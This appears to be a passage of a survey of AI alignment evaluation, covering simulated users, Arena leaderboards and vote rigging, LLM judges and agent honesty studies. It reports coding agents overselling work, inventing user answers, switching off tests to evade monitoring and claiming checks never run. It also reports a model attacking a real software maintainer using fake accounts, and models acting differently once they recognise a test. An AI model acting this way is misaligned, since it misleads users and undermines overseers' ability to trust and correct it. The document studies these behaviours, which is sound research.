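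Agents can also proceed on an assumption and tell the user what it is. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) included this behavior in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a study of deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They first collected 203 pairs of queries from three junior researchers who had reworded a question after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 pairs, the final query contained information that the first one lacked, most often the scope of the question (45%) or a precise technical term (37%). Wen and colleagues then removed such details from queries in three existing benchmarks and classified the agents' responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or gave no sign of noticing a gap. GPT-5.4 mini assigned the categories and agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 responses (a Cohen's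 kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In tests of three agents on three benchmarks, the agents gave no sign of noticing that details were missing in 48% to 93% of responses to the vaguest queries. They asked for the details in at most 18% of responses, partly because one of the agents, DR Tulu, does not support conversations of more than one turn. Removing all the details cut the agents' scores by 60% to 65% on the ResearchQA benchmark and by 26% to 53% on the other two. On those two benchmarks, the researchers checked two agents' citations and found that the sources supported the agents' claims about as often as before, even though the answers addressed a different question from the one the user meant.

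Whether this was a mistake depends on the query. One was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But the shortened question makes sense on its own, and most experts would probably answer it without asking for more detail. The category for failing to notice missing information therefore includes some reasonable answers.

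Stating an assumption did not reliably help. In three of the four conditions, responses with a stated assumption lost more quality than those that showed no awareness of a gap. This is weak evidence against stating assumptions, because agents may be more likely to state them when a query is especially unclear. The scores also don't measure one benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can see at once if the agent has misunderstood.

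### Users who change their minds

In all these tests the user's intent stays the same. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks also assume users convey their intent accurately and completely throughout. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, makes neither assumption. A simulated user's first request misstates or omits part of what they want, and they may later want something else without saying so. An agent's question can prompt the change, much as a shop assistant's question about colour can make a customer reconsider.

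The simulated user also has limited patience, which follows the rule

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − c(aₜ),

where bₜ is the patience left at turn t and c(aₜ) is the cost of the agent's action. A question uses up some patience, and a proposal that the user rejects uses up more. Once the agent can no longer afford to ask, it has to act on what it knows. This is more realistic than deducting points for questions afterwards, because a real user who loses patience stops answering. The researchers also made sure that agents which ask more do not face more changes of mind, by drawing all the changes from one fixed pool.

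The agent can discover silent changes by asking or by proposing a solution, so they seem fairer than AM-Bench's hidden limits. Zhang and colleagues found that better interaction consistently helped, but agents still did far worse than when they knew the user's intent. They also report that the same kinds of miscommunication and changing intent were common in real sessions on a commercial agent platform.

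### How simulated users compare with people

In tests that involve a conversation, hiring people to answer the agent in every run is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually have a language model play the user. In the simplest design, the model receives a written description of a customer and a goal and improvises the rest. In Drift-Bench++, a conventional program controls what the user reveals and when they change their mind, and the model only works out what a question refers to and words the reply.

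Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for shops and airlines. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators made the tasks easier for the agent than people did. These models tended to give all the details at once and to be polite about the agent's mistakes. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its turns and brief in 1.0%, while people were polite in 15.3% and brief in 29.0%.

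The researchers combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer models may do better, but outside OpenAI's GPT series more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. In a small trial with GPT-5 mini, instructions to behave more like a person made some habits more realistic but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6. The human participants were playing a role, so customers with their own money at stake might differ from simulators even more.

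Simulated users can make an agent look worse than it is on some tasks and better on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with one. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact of how the researchers chose the tasks. They used results from five simulated runs, so the hardest group is likely to include some tasks on which the agent had just been unlucky.

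Their other findings do not have this problem. Across all the retail tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, which a reader could easily mistake for an improvement in the agent. The simulator's results also differed more from those of speakers of African American Vernacular English, by an average of 20.3 points, than from those of speakers of Standard American English, by an average of 11.7. The agent's success rate was 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English.

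Detailed personal profiles can make simulators more realistic, but models do not always act on them. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed traits such as veganism among hundreds of other details and checked, for instance, whether the model ordered meat. The best model acted in line with the profile in 84.7% of tasks. When the researchers presented the same situation as a survey, a chat, a website and a desktop program, models stayed in character on all four only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time. A perfect score would mean only that the model matched the written profile, which may not resemble any real person.

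Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, instead drew their profiles from real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and designs. Each profile records what the person wanted, their requirements and manner, and when they would be satisfied. The simulated user makes the same opening request to a new agent and can inspect the files it produces. Some replays still went wrong in ways that would distort a test. One simulated user, who wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel, said "perfect" both to an agent that had made the images and to one that had only written prompts for making them elsewhere. In another case, the real user had complained that a program was not updating, but the simulated user found faults in the code and told the agent how to fix them.

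The researchers also tested whether four existing sets of realism measures would detect such problems, using simulators with ten planted faults, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Two sets detected six faults, one detected five, and the behavioural index from the τ-bench comparison detected none. None of the four detected the favouritism. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same team chose the faults and counted one as detected if any single measure fell. The score on one of their comparisons with real users improved when they cut conversations short, because the unaltered simulator talked for longer than people do.

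A simulator can be unrealistic and still rank agents correctly, which is often all that a benchmark needs. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this with six simulators, 351 real sessions and nine agents, using the satisfaction of real users as the reference. The best ranking came from a simulator published with an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena, and had a rank correlation of 0.67. If there were no ties, that simulator put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, while the one that behaved most like the real population, a profile-based simulator running on Claude Sonnet 5, got 26 right. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the same LLM judge estimated satisfaction in the real and the simulated conversations, and any bias it has towards particular agents would affect both rankings.

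## Human preference as a measure of alignment

The person who made a request is usually the best judge of whether a model interpreted it correctly, because they know what they meant. Arena, a public website, collects such judgements as votes. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), it opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026.

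*Chatbot Arena* (2024) measures human preference through blind pairwise comparison. A visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer, declares a tie or calls both answers bad. The site reveals the models' names only afterward, so a developer's reputation can't sway the vote. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard at Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes.

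### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. On the usual Elo scale, familiar from chess, the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two ratings. If i leads by 100 points, this comes to 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), so a 100-point lead predicts that i will win 64% of decisive votes.

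The fitted ratings are those that make the actual votes most probable. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be compared even if no one has voted between them directly. Chatbot Arena counted a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls their ratings closer together.

The gaps at the top of the leaderboard are small. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the second model and 34 more than the fifteenth. Those gaps correspond to expected win rates of 51% and 55% in decisive votes. Ratings also reflect only which of two answers people preferred, so a model can win a vote with a poor answer if the other one is worse.

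Treating a high rating as evidence of human alignment assumes that voters can tell which answer is better and that their requests resemble what people need from these models. It also assumes that the site treats all models fairly when it collects votes, and that a single ranking can represent people who want different things.

### What voters can judge

Voters usually recognise a correct answer, but not always. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. They selected mathematical questions with a definite answer, had two language models mark the replies, and kept the 2,143 comparisons on which the markers agreed. In 23% of these, one reply was right and the other wrong, and in those cases voters chose the right one 74% of the time. The questions they misjudged included problems with taxes, discount rates and square roots, where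 an error is hard to spot without redoing the calculation.

Voters also picked winners when the answers differed little in quality. They chose a winner in 56% of mathematical comparisons where both replies were correct, and in 79% of comparisons where the prompt was only a greeting such as "hi there". These arbitrary choices mostly add noise, which more votes can average out. A shared preference for a certain style is a more serious problem because it consistently favours the same models.

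In August 2024 the site's researchers introduced a correction for this. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the rating model, so that the probability of a win depends on the models' strengths and also on differences in length and formatting. They measured the difference in length as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

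A 20-token difference counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). Length was the dominant factor. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) later extended the method to the tone of an answer.

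Correcting for length can deny a model credit it deserves, because an answer may be longer when it shows its reasoning, which can also make it better. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis could not separate a preference for length itself from a preference for the merits that come with it.

Correcting for style still doesn't show whether an answer is true. In July 2026 Arena introduced a factuality leaderboard that checks this. Its system samples comparisons at random, extracts the claims in each answer that someone could verify on the web, and has search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a second, artificial vote, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits one set of ratings to both kinds of vote, giving the factual votes a default weight of 25%. An answer that makes no checkable claims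 cannot lose on factuality, so only the human votes discourage evasive answers.

After checking more than 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and human preference. As Arena gave factuality more weight, the ratings of OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rose or held steady, while those of Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady. This is good evidence that a high preference rating is a weak indicator of accuracy. Arena launched the factuality adjustment as an optional setting, so the default ranking still relied on voters to notice errors.

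### Which requests the votes cover

Anyone can submit any request to Arena, so its requests cover a wider range than a fixed set of test questions. But its visitors are not typical users. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. Visitors also test models with well-known puzzles, and 205 of them asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry".

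The mix of requests affects how models rank. The ranking for data processing and analysis had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for this category. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. For choosing a model for one kind of work, the ranking for that work is a better guide than the overall ranking, although it is based on fewer votes.

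Arena has taken steps in this direction. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 Arena began discarding most copies of very common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and that in November 2025 it added separate rankings for eight occupational fields. Arena had also been converting a tenth of ordinary conversations with a single model into blind comparisons, and in May 2026 it began counting those votes. These conversations contain longer and harder requests, but they brought two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the rating model, as it does for style.

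Blind comparisons of chat answers are also weak evidence of how well a model carries out long tasks. Arena has run a separate leaderboard for such tasks, Agent Arena, since June 2026.

### Private testing and access to data

The best-known criticism of the site is that it gave large developers an advantage. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers could test many unnamed versions of a model at once and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the site and Google had 10.

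Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. If R̂₁ to R̂ₙ are the estimated ratings of n such versions, then

E[max(R̂₁, …, R̂ₙ)] > E[R̂ₖ],

where E is the average over many repetitions and R̂ₖ is the rating of any one version. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. With that much uncertainty, the higher of two identical copies will on average score about 6 points too high. Two versions of a larger model that did differ scored 1,059 and 1,097.

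Arena correctly replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, but a developer can still publish whichever score is higher. Arena's better argument is that the advantage from doing this, which it put at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena also objected that the gains in the researchers' simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. The simulation is weak evidence, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

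An 11-point advantage would raise a model's predicted share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50% to 52%. It could still matter for publicity, because 11 points separated third place from tenth on the November 2026 leaderboard.

If the versions a developer tests privately really differ, the developer can find the one that voters like best, and new votes do not remove that advantage. Arena considers this good, since a benchmark should help developers identify their best models. That holds only as far as voters reward the right qualities. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

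Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its comparisons and that the researchers had left many of them out. But the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it is fair for two companies to receive as much data as all the open models combined.

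When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an LLM judge, so the experiment does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters. It does suggest that developers with more Arena data can better prepare their models for the requests that visitors make.

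Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, and since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. These changes do little to change access to data. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased versions, and Arena privately gives them the results, along with conversation data to help them improve their models.

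### How few votes can change first place

With ratings this close, a few votes can decide which model comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. Neither human nor LLM judges produced consistently more fragile rankings.

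Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding and reversing votes. The table gives the smallest numbers of removed or reversed votes they found that changed which model ranked first.

| Data | Comparisons | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, text | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena, questions about images | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
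| WebDev Arena, building websites | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| Basketball games, top 50 teams | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

These are worst cases, in which someone picks the votes that matter most. Random changes hardly affected the ranking. Producing a new order that was clear of the margins of error took about 13 times as many changes on average. The basketball results were almost as fragile as the chat votes, which suggests that the cause is more a close contest at the top than anything peculiar to language models. The order of closely rated models therefore means little, while large gaps are much more secure.

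An attacker can also manipulate the rankings deliberately by choosing which votes to cast. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested two strategies on about 1.7 million past votes. The simpler one is to recognise the target model from its answers and always vote for it, but this is slow because any one model appeared in only about 1% of new comparisons. The more efficient strategy exploits the fact that ratings are linked, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank, for instance by lowering a rival's rating. A few hundred such votes were enough to improve a model's position.

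In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also discards comparisons in which a user tries to make a model reveal its identity. These filters probably catch careless attackers more easily than those who imitate ordinary voters.

### One ranking for many people

A single ranking can misrepresent voters even if every vote is honest and well informed. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the vote. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

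*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that different groups of voters in Arena's data often have opposite preferences between the same two models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured such differences among 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, who compared 28 models in conversations on topics they chose. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, so they have an interest in showing that representative samples matter.

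Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of ranking first overall, so a single ranking can be adequate for a clear leader but misleading for the models behind it.

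On some subjects, it isn't obvious how to interpret a majority vote. Jung and colleagues looked at 81 political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side and the other set out several views. The one-sided answer won 54% of the time, and the difference from 50% could easily be due to chance. A win for a one-sided answer may show only that the voter agreed with it.

Petrova and colleagues also asked participants which model was better on trust, ethics and safety. 65% of those comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when participants were asked which model was better overall. Models rarely have a chance to behave dangerously in ordinary conversation, so most people have nothing to judge, and votes are a poor way to measure this part of alignment. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which is instead based on failures, such as unauthorised actions, found in records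 of agents at work.

### Language models in place of voters

Human votes take days to accumulate, so evaluators often use an LLM judge to choose between answers. Two early benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, made this common in 2023. Each had a fixed set of open-ended questions and used a strong model such as GPT-4 as the judge. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, compared both with human votes on 20 leading models. The rank correlation was 91.3% for MT-Bench and 90.8% for a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length. After LMSYS accounted for uncertainty in the scores, agreement was about 25% for MT-Bench and 81.2% for AlpacaEval. MT-Bench scores separated strong models from weak ones but seldom distinguished models of similar quality.

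Judges also favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own writing, as Zhao and colleagues noted. Evaluators can detect position bias by swapping the two answers and checking whether the judge still chooses the same one. They can correct for length statistically and compare judges from different developers to see whether each favours its own developer's models.

People share some of these faults. Arena's voters favoured longer answers, and in the converted conversations they favoured the answer on the left. A judge that prefers long answers may therefore agree with voters more often because it shares their bias, so high agreement with people does not prove that a judge is unbiased.

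Evidence from 2026 suggests that language models are now fairly reliable judges for ranking other models, but less reliable for close individual decisions. ComplexIF's three judges differed in strictness but ranked the models almost identically, so a strong bias towards their own developers' models is unlikely. Those judges had a list of criteria to apply, and choosing between two good answers without one is harder. Arena trained a model on millions of its votes and found that it predicted people's choices 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models did. The general-purpose judges performed worst when neither answer was clearly better.

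Since July 2026, Arena has used models trained in this way to give new entries a provisional score, which it calls AutoEval, until enough people have voted. For models released after April 2026, when the training data ended, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart. Neighbouring models in the top fifteen of the November 2026 leaderboard were at most 8 points apart, so AutoEval is much less reliable for ordering them.

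A model trained to predict votes will presumably learn the voters' mistakes as well as their preferences. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which people were less sensitive to errors than advanced LLM judges, so when an LLM judge and a voter disagree about a tax calculation, the judge may be right.

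## Honesty and harmlessness in answers and in actions

Evaluators learn little about honesty and harmlessness from preference votes, so they also test these two parts of human alignment directly. An honest model does not give people an impression of the world, or of its own work, that contradicts its evidence. A harmless model does not cause serious harm or help others cause it. Early tests covered single answers, while many newer ones cover what an agent does with its tools. The same model can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

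### The question sets of 2023

The 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues used four sets of questions and sentences that date from 2018 to 2021.

| Set | What the model receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a myth or misconception | How often its answers are true |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other | How often it gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability |
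| WinoGender | 720 sentences in which a pronoun refers either to a worker or to somebody else | Whether it links the pronoun to the right person, whatever the gender |
| RealToxicityPrompts | About 100,000 sentence openings from the web | How toxic its continuations are, according to a classifier |

TruthfulQA comes closest to testing honesty, but it mostly measures whether a model repeats popular errors. A model can fail a question because it learned a myth in training, which is not dishonesty. Even a model that answers every question correctly may still tell a user that it ran a check when it did not. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of prewritten sentences, which reveals little about how a model would write a job reference or which applicants an agent would reject. RealToxicityPrompts penalises abusive wording, so a politely written scam email would pass.

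Newer tests of answers are better designed. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that rewards models for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. One of the index's five parts checks whether refusals withstand common jailbreaking techniques.

### From answers to actions

An agent can refuse a request in words after it has already started to carry it out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* that Arena tested for this in December 2026. Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations, covering cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy, and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox with no internet connection. Other models judged whether the tested models had helped. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after taking an action.

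The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Over five attempts per request, they complied at least once with 28.8% of requests. If the models were equally likely to comply with every request, that figure would be about 56% (1 − 0.85⁵), so compliance must be concentrated in certain requests. The models complied more often with requests for scams (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%).

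PropensityBench, which gave agents one safe tool and one harmful one, had already shown that a model can call an action unsafe and still take it. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) measured how a model's conduct changes as it gets closer to acting. Its 159 scenarios, based on American court cases, give the model an opportunity to deceive somebody without instructing it to. For example, a model may have to decide whether to describe product tests as "independent" when the company paid for them. Across 20 models, the fraud rate was 3.0% when they advised a user, 14.7% when they drafted a message for the user to send, and 21.4% when they acted on the user's behalf.

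The facts of each case stayed the same, so the form of the task may explain part of the sevenfold rise. Advice can discuss several options, but a message to a customer either discloses an awkward fact or omits it. This fits the finding that the models committed fraud more often by concealment than by misrepresentation. Some models committed fraud even though they had identified the legal risk. Kolt also found that instructing models to obey the law reduced the rate of fraud, while instructing them to maximise profit raised it.

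### What agents report about their own work

Those tests used staged situations. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for analysing agents, looked for dishonesty in ordinary work instead. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use.

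The study counted two behaviours. An agent oversells its work if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or better checked than the record supports. An agent evades monitoring if it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by switching off a test.

An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5, read each session with a rubric. To detect overselling, the judge listed the agent's claims and compared them with the tool results. A claim counted as overselling if the results contradicted it, or if the agent said it had verified something it never tested. It did not count if the agent had named the specific gap, or if an accurate report would have required knowledge the agent lacked. A false claim still counted if the agent later corrected it.

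The judge also marked some cases as severe because the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a planned product, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved them all as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen the link. It had good reason to expect the link was there, and the user could quickly check.

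A Claude model drafted the rubrics from descriptions and annotated sessions, and the team edited the drafts by hand. The team tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, compared the results with a small set of human labels, and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe verdict. Uncertain cases counted as not severe, so the published rates are more likely to be too low than too high, especially since omissions, as Zhang notes, were hard to detect.

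| Sessions | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The study's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, each rate is about 1.1%. No single rate describes coding agents in general, because the rates depend heavily on who is using the agents and for what. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written explicit rules for code review. Many other sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher than 1.9%.

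These data cannot show which models are more honest, because people chose different models for different tasks. Arena can avoid this problem on its agent platform by assigning a model to each session at random. The effect of a model m on an outcome Y, such as whether the user marked the task a success, is then

effect(m) = E[Y | m] − E[Y | baseline],

where E is the average over sessions and the baseline is typically an equal mix of all the models. Arena designed this method for its June 2026 leaderboard of agents. While developing it, Arena also noticed that agents sometimes presented unfinished work as complete when they could have admitted the gap, a habit it called "bluffing".

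The Arena Alignment Index, which followed in October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. Arena reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models and that alignment had improved from one generation to the next. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. Transluce found much the same faults in a collection about ten times as large.

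### A stated judgement and an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied a case where a model's answers and actions diverged. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the incident as serious but says it caused no real-world harm.

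During the attack, the model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a harness often replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task, with a simulator supplying the tool results, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

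With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked as often as before. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every run.

An explicit ban worked much better than the facts did. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This fits AM-Bench, where agents mostly respected explicit limits in their instructions. Three attacks are still worrying after such a plain order, even though the order was in a summary and not in the system prompt or the user's message, where such orders normally appear.

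The model may have attacked without weighing the harm. Among runs that ended in an attack, the share with any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. An answer-based test asks a direct question, which draws the model's attention to the maintainer, whom it might otherwise never consider while it works.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it took an instruction file for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers use such files too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that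 training had favoured finishing the task, but their evidence about the training is indirect.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear for just three models, all from Anthropic.

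### When a model recognises the test

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Among Anthropic's more recent models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of alignment, which makes this apparent progress less certain. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. Evaluators mainly measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion or by asking the model afterwards what the task was for. For Mythos 5, the first method gave 2% and the second 45%. The first misses any recognition that the model does not write down, and the second may prompt a suspicion that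 played no part in the run, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

The effect on a result is easiest to see in a formula. If e is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, the observed rate of misconduct is

r = e × rₐ + (1 − e) × rᵤ,

where rₐ is the rate when it recognises the test and rᵤ is the rate when it does not. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs and recognises the test in 90%. If it always behaves well when it recognises the test, its rate in the other runs is 0.02 / 0.1, or 20%. A score that looks nearly clean can therefore hide a serious problem.

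A high rate is much harder to dismiss, since recognition of this kind can only lower it. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs, although it could identify the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked. These figures add up to more than 100%, so if each answer reflects the run it followed, the model must have attacked in some runs whose purpose it could identify.

A model may also conclude that nothing around it is real and that its actions cannot hurt anyone, which can make bad results look worse than they are. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% is a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat misconduct in such runs as important evidence of misalignment. The incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real people. GPT-6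 Astra's attacks were also outside its instructions, whether or not the targets existed.

Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously attempted to sabotage safety research in UK AISI's tests, but UK AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being evaluated.

### Constructed scenarios and real sessions

Using real sessions largely avoids this problem, although Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models have claimed to be in a simulation even during ordinary use. Constructed scenarios, however, let evaluators change one fact at a time, as in the AISI experiment, and create situations that rarely arise by chance. If a kind of misconduct occurred once in 10,000 sessions, a sample of 8,600 would have about a 42% chance of containing no examples.

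The two approaches can produce very different figures for similar behaviour. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared the agents' reports with records of which files the agents had opened. In two-thirds of runs, the agents left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs they did not tell the user. Reports were therefore misleading in roughly half of all runs, compared with a rate of 1.8% for severe overselling in SWE-chat.

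Both figures can be right. Smyth and colleagues counted any failure to disclose a skipped file, while Transluce's 1.8% includes only severe cases. A long review also gives every agent a chance to skip work, which many everyday sessions do not. Labels in the constructed test are more certain because a program can list which files an agent opened. The researchers also planted defects in the material to measure the consequences of misleading reports. In runs with such reports, agents missed these defects almost twice as often as in runs where they looked at every file.

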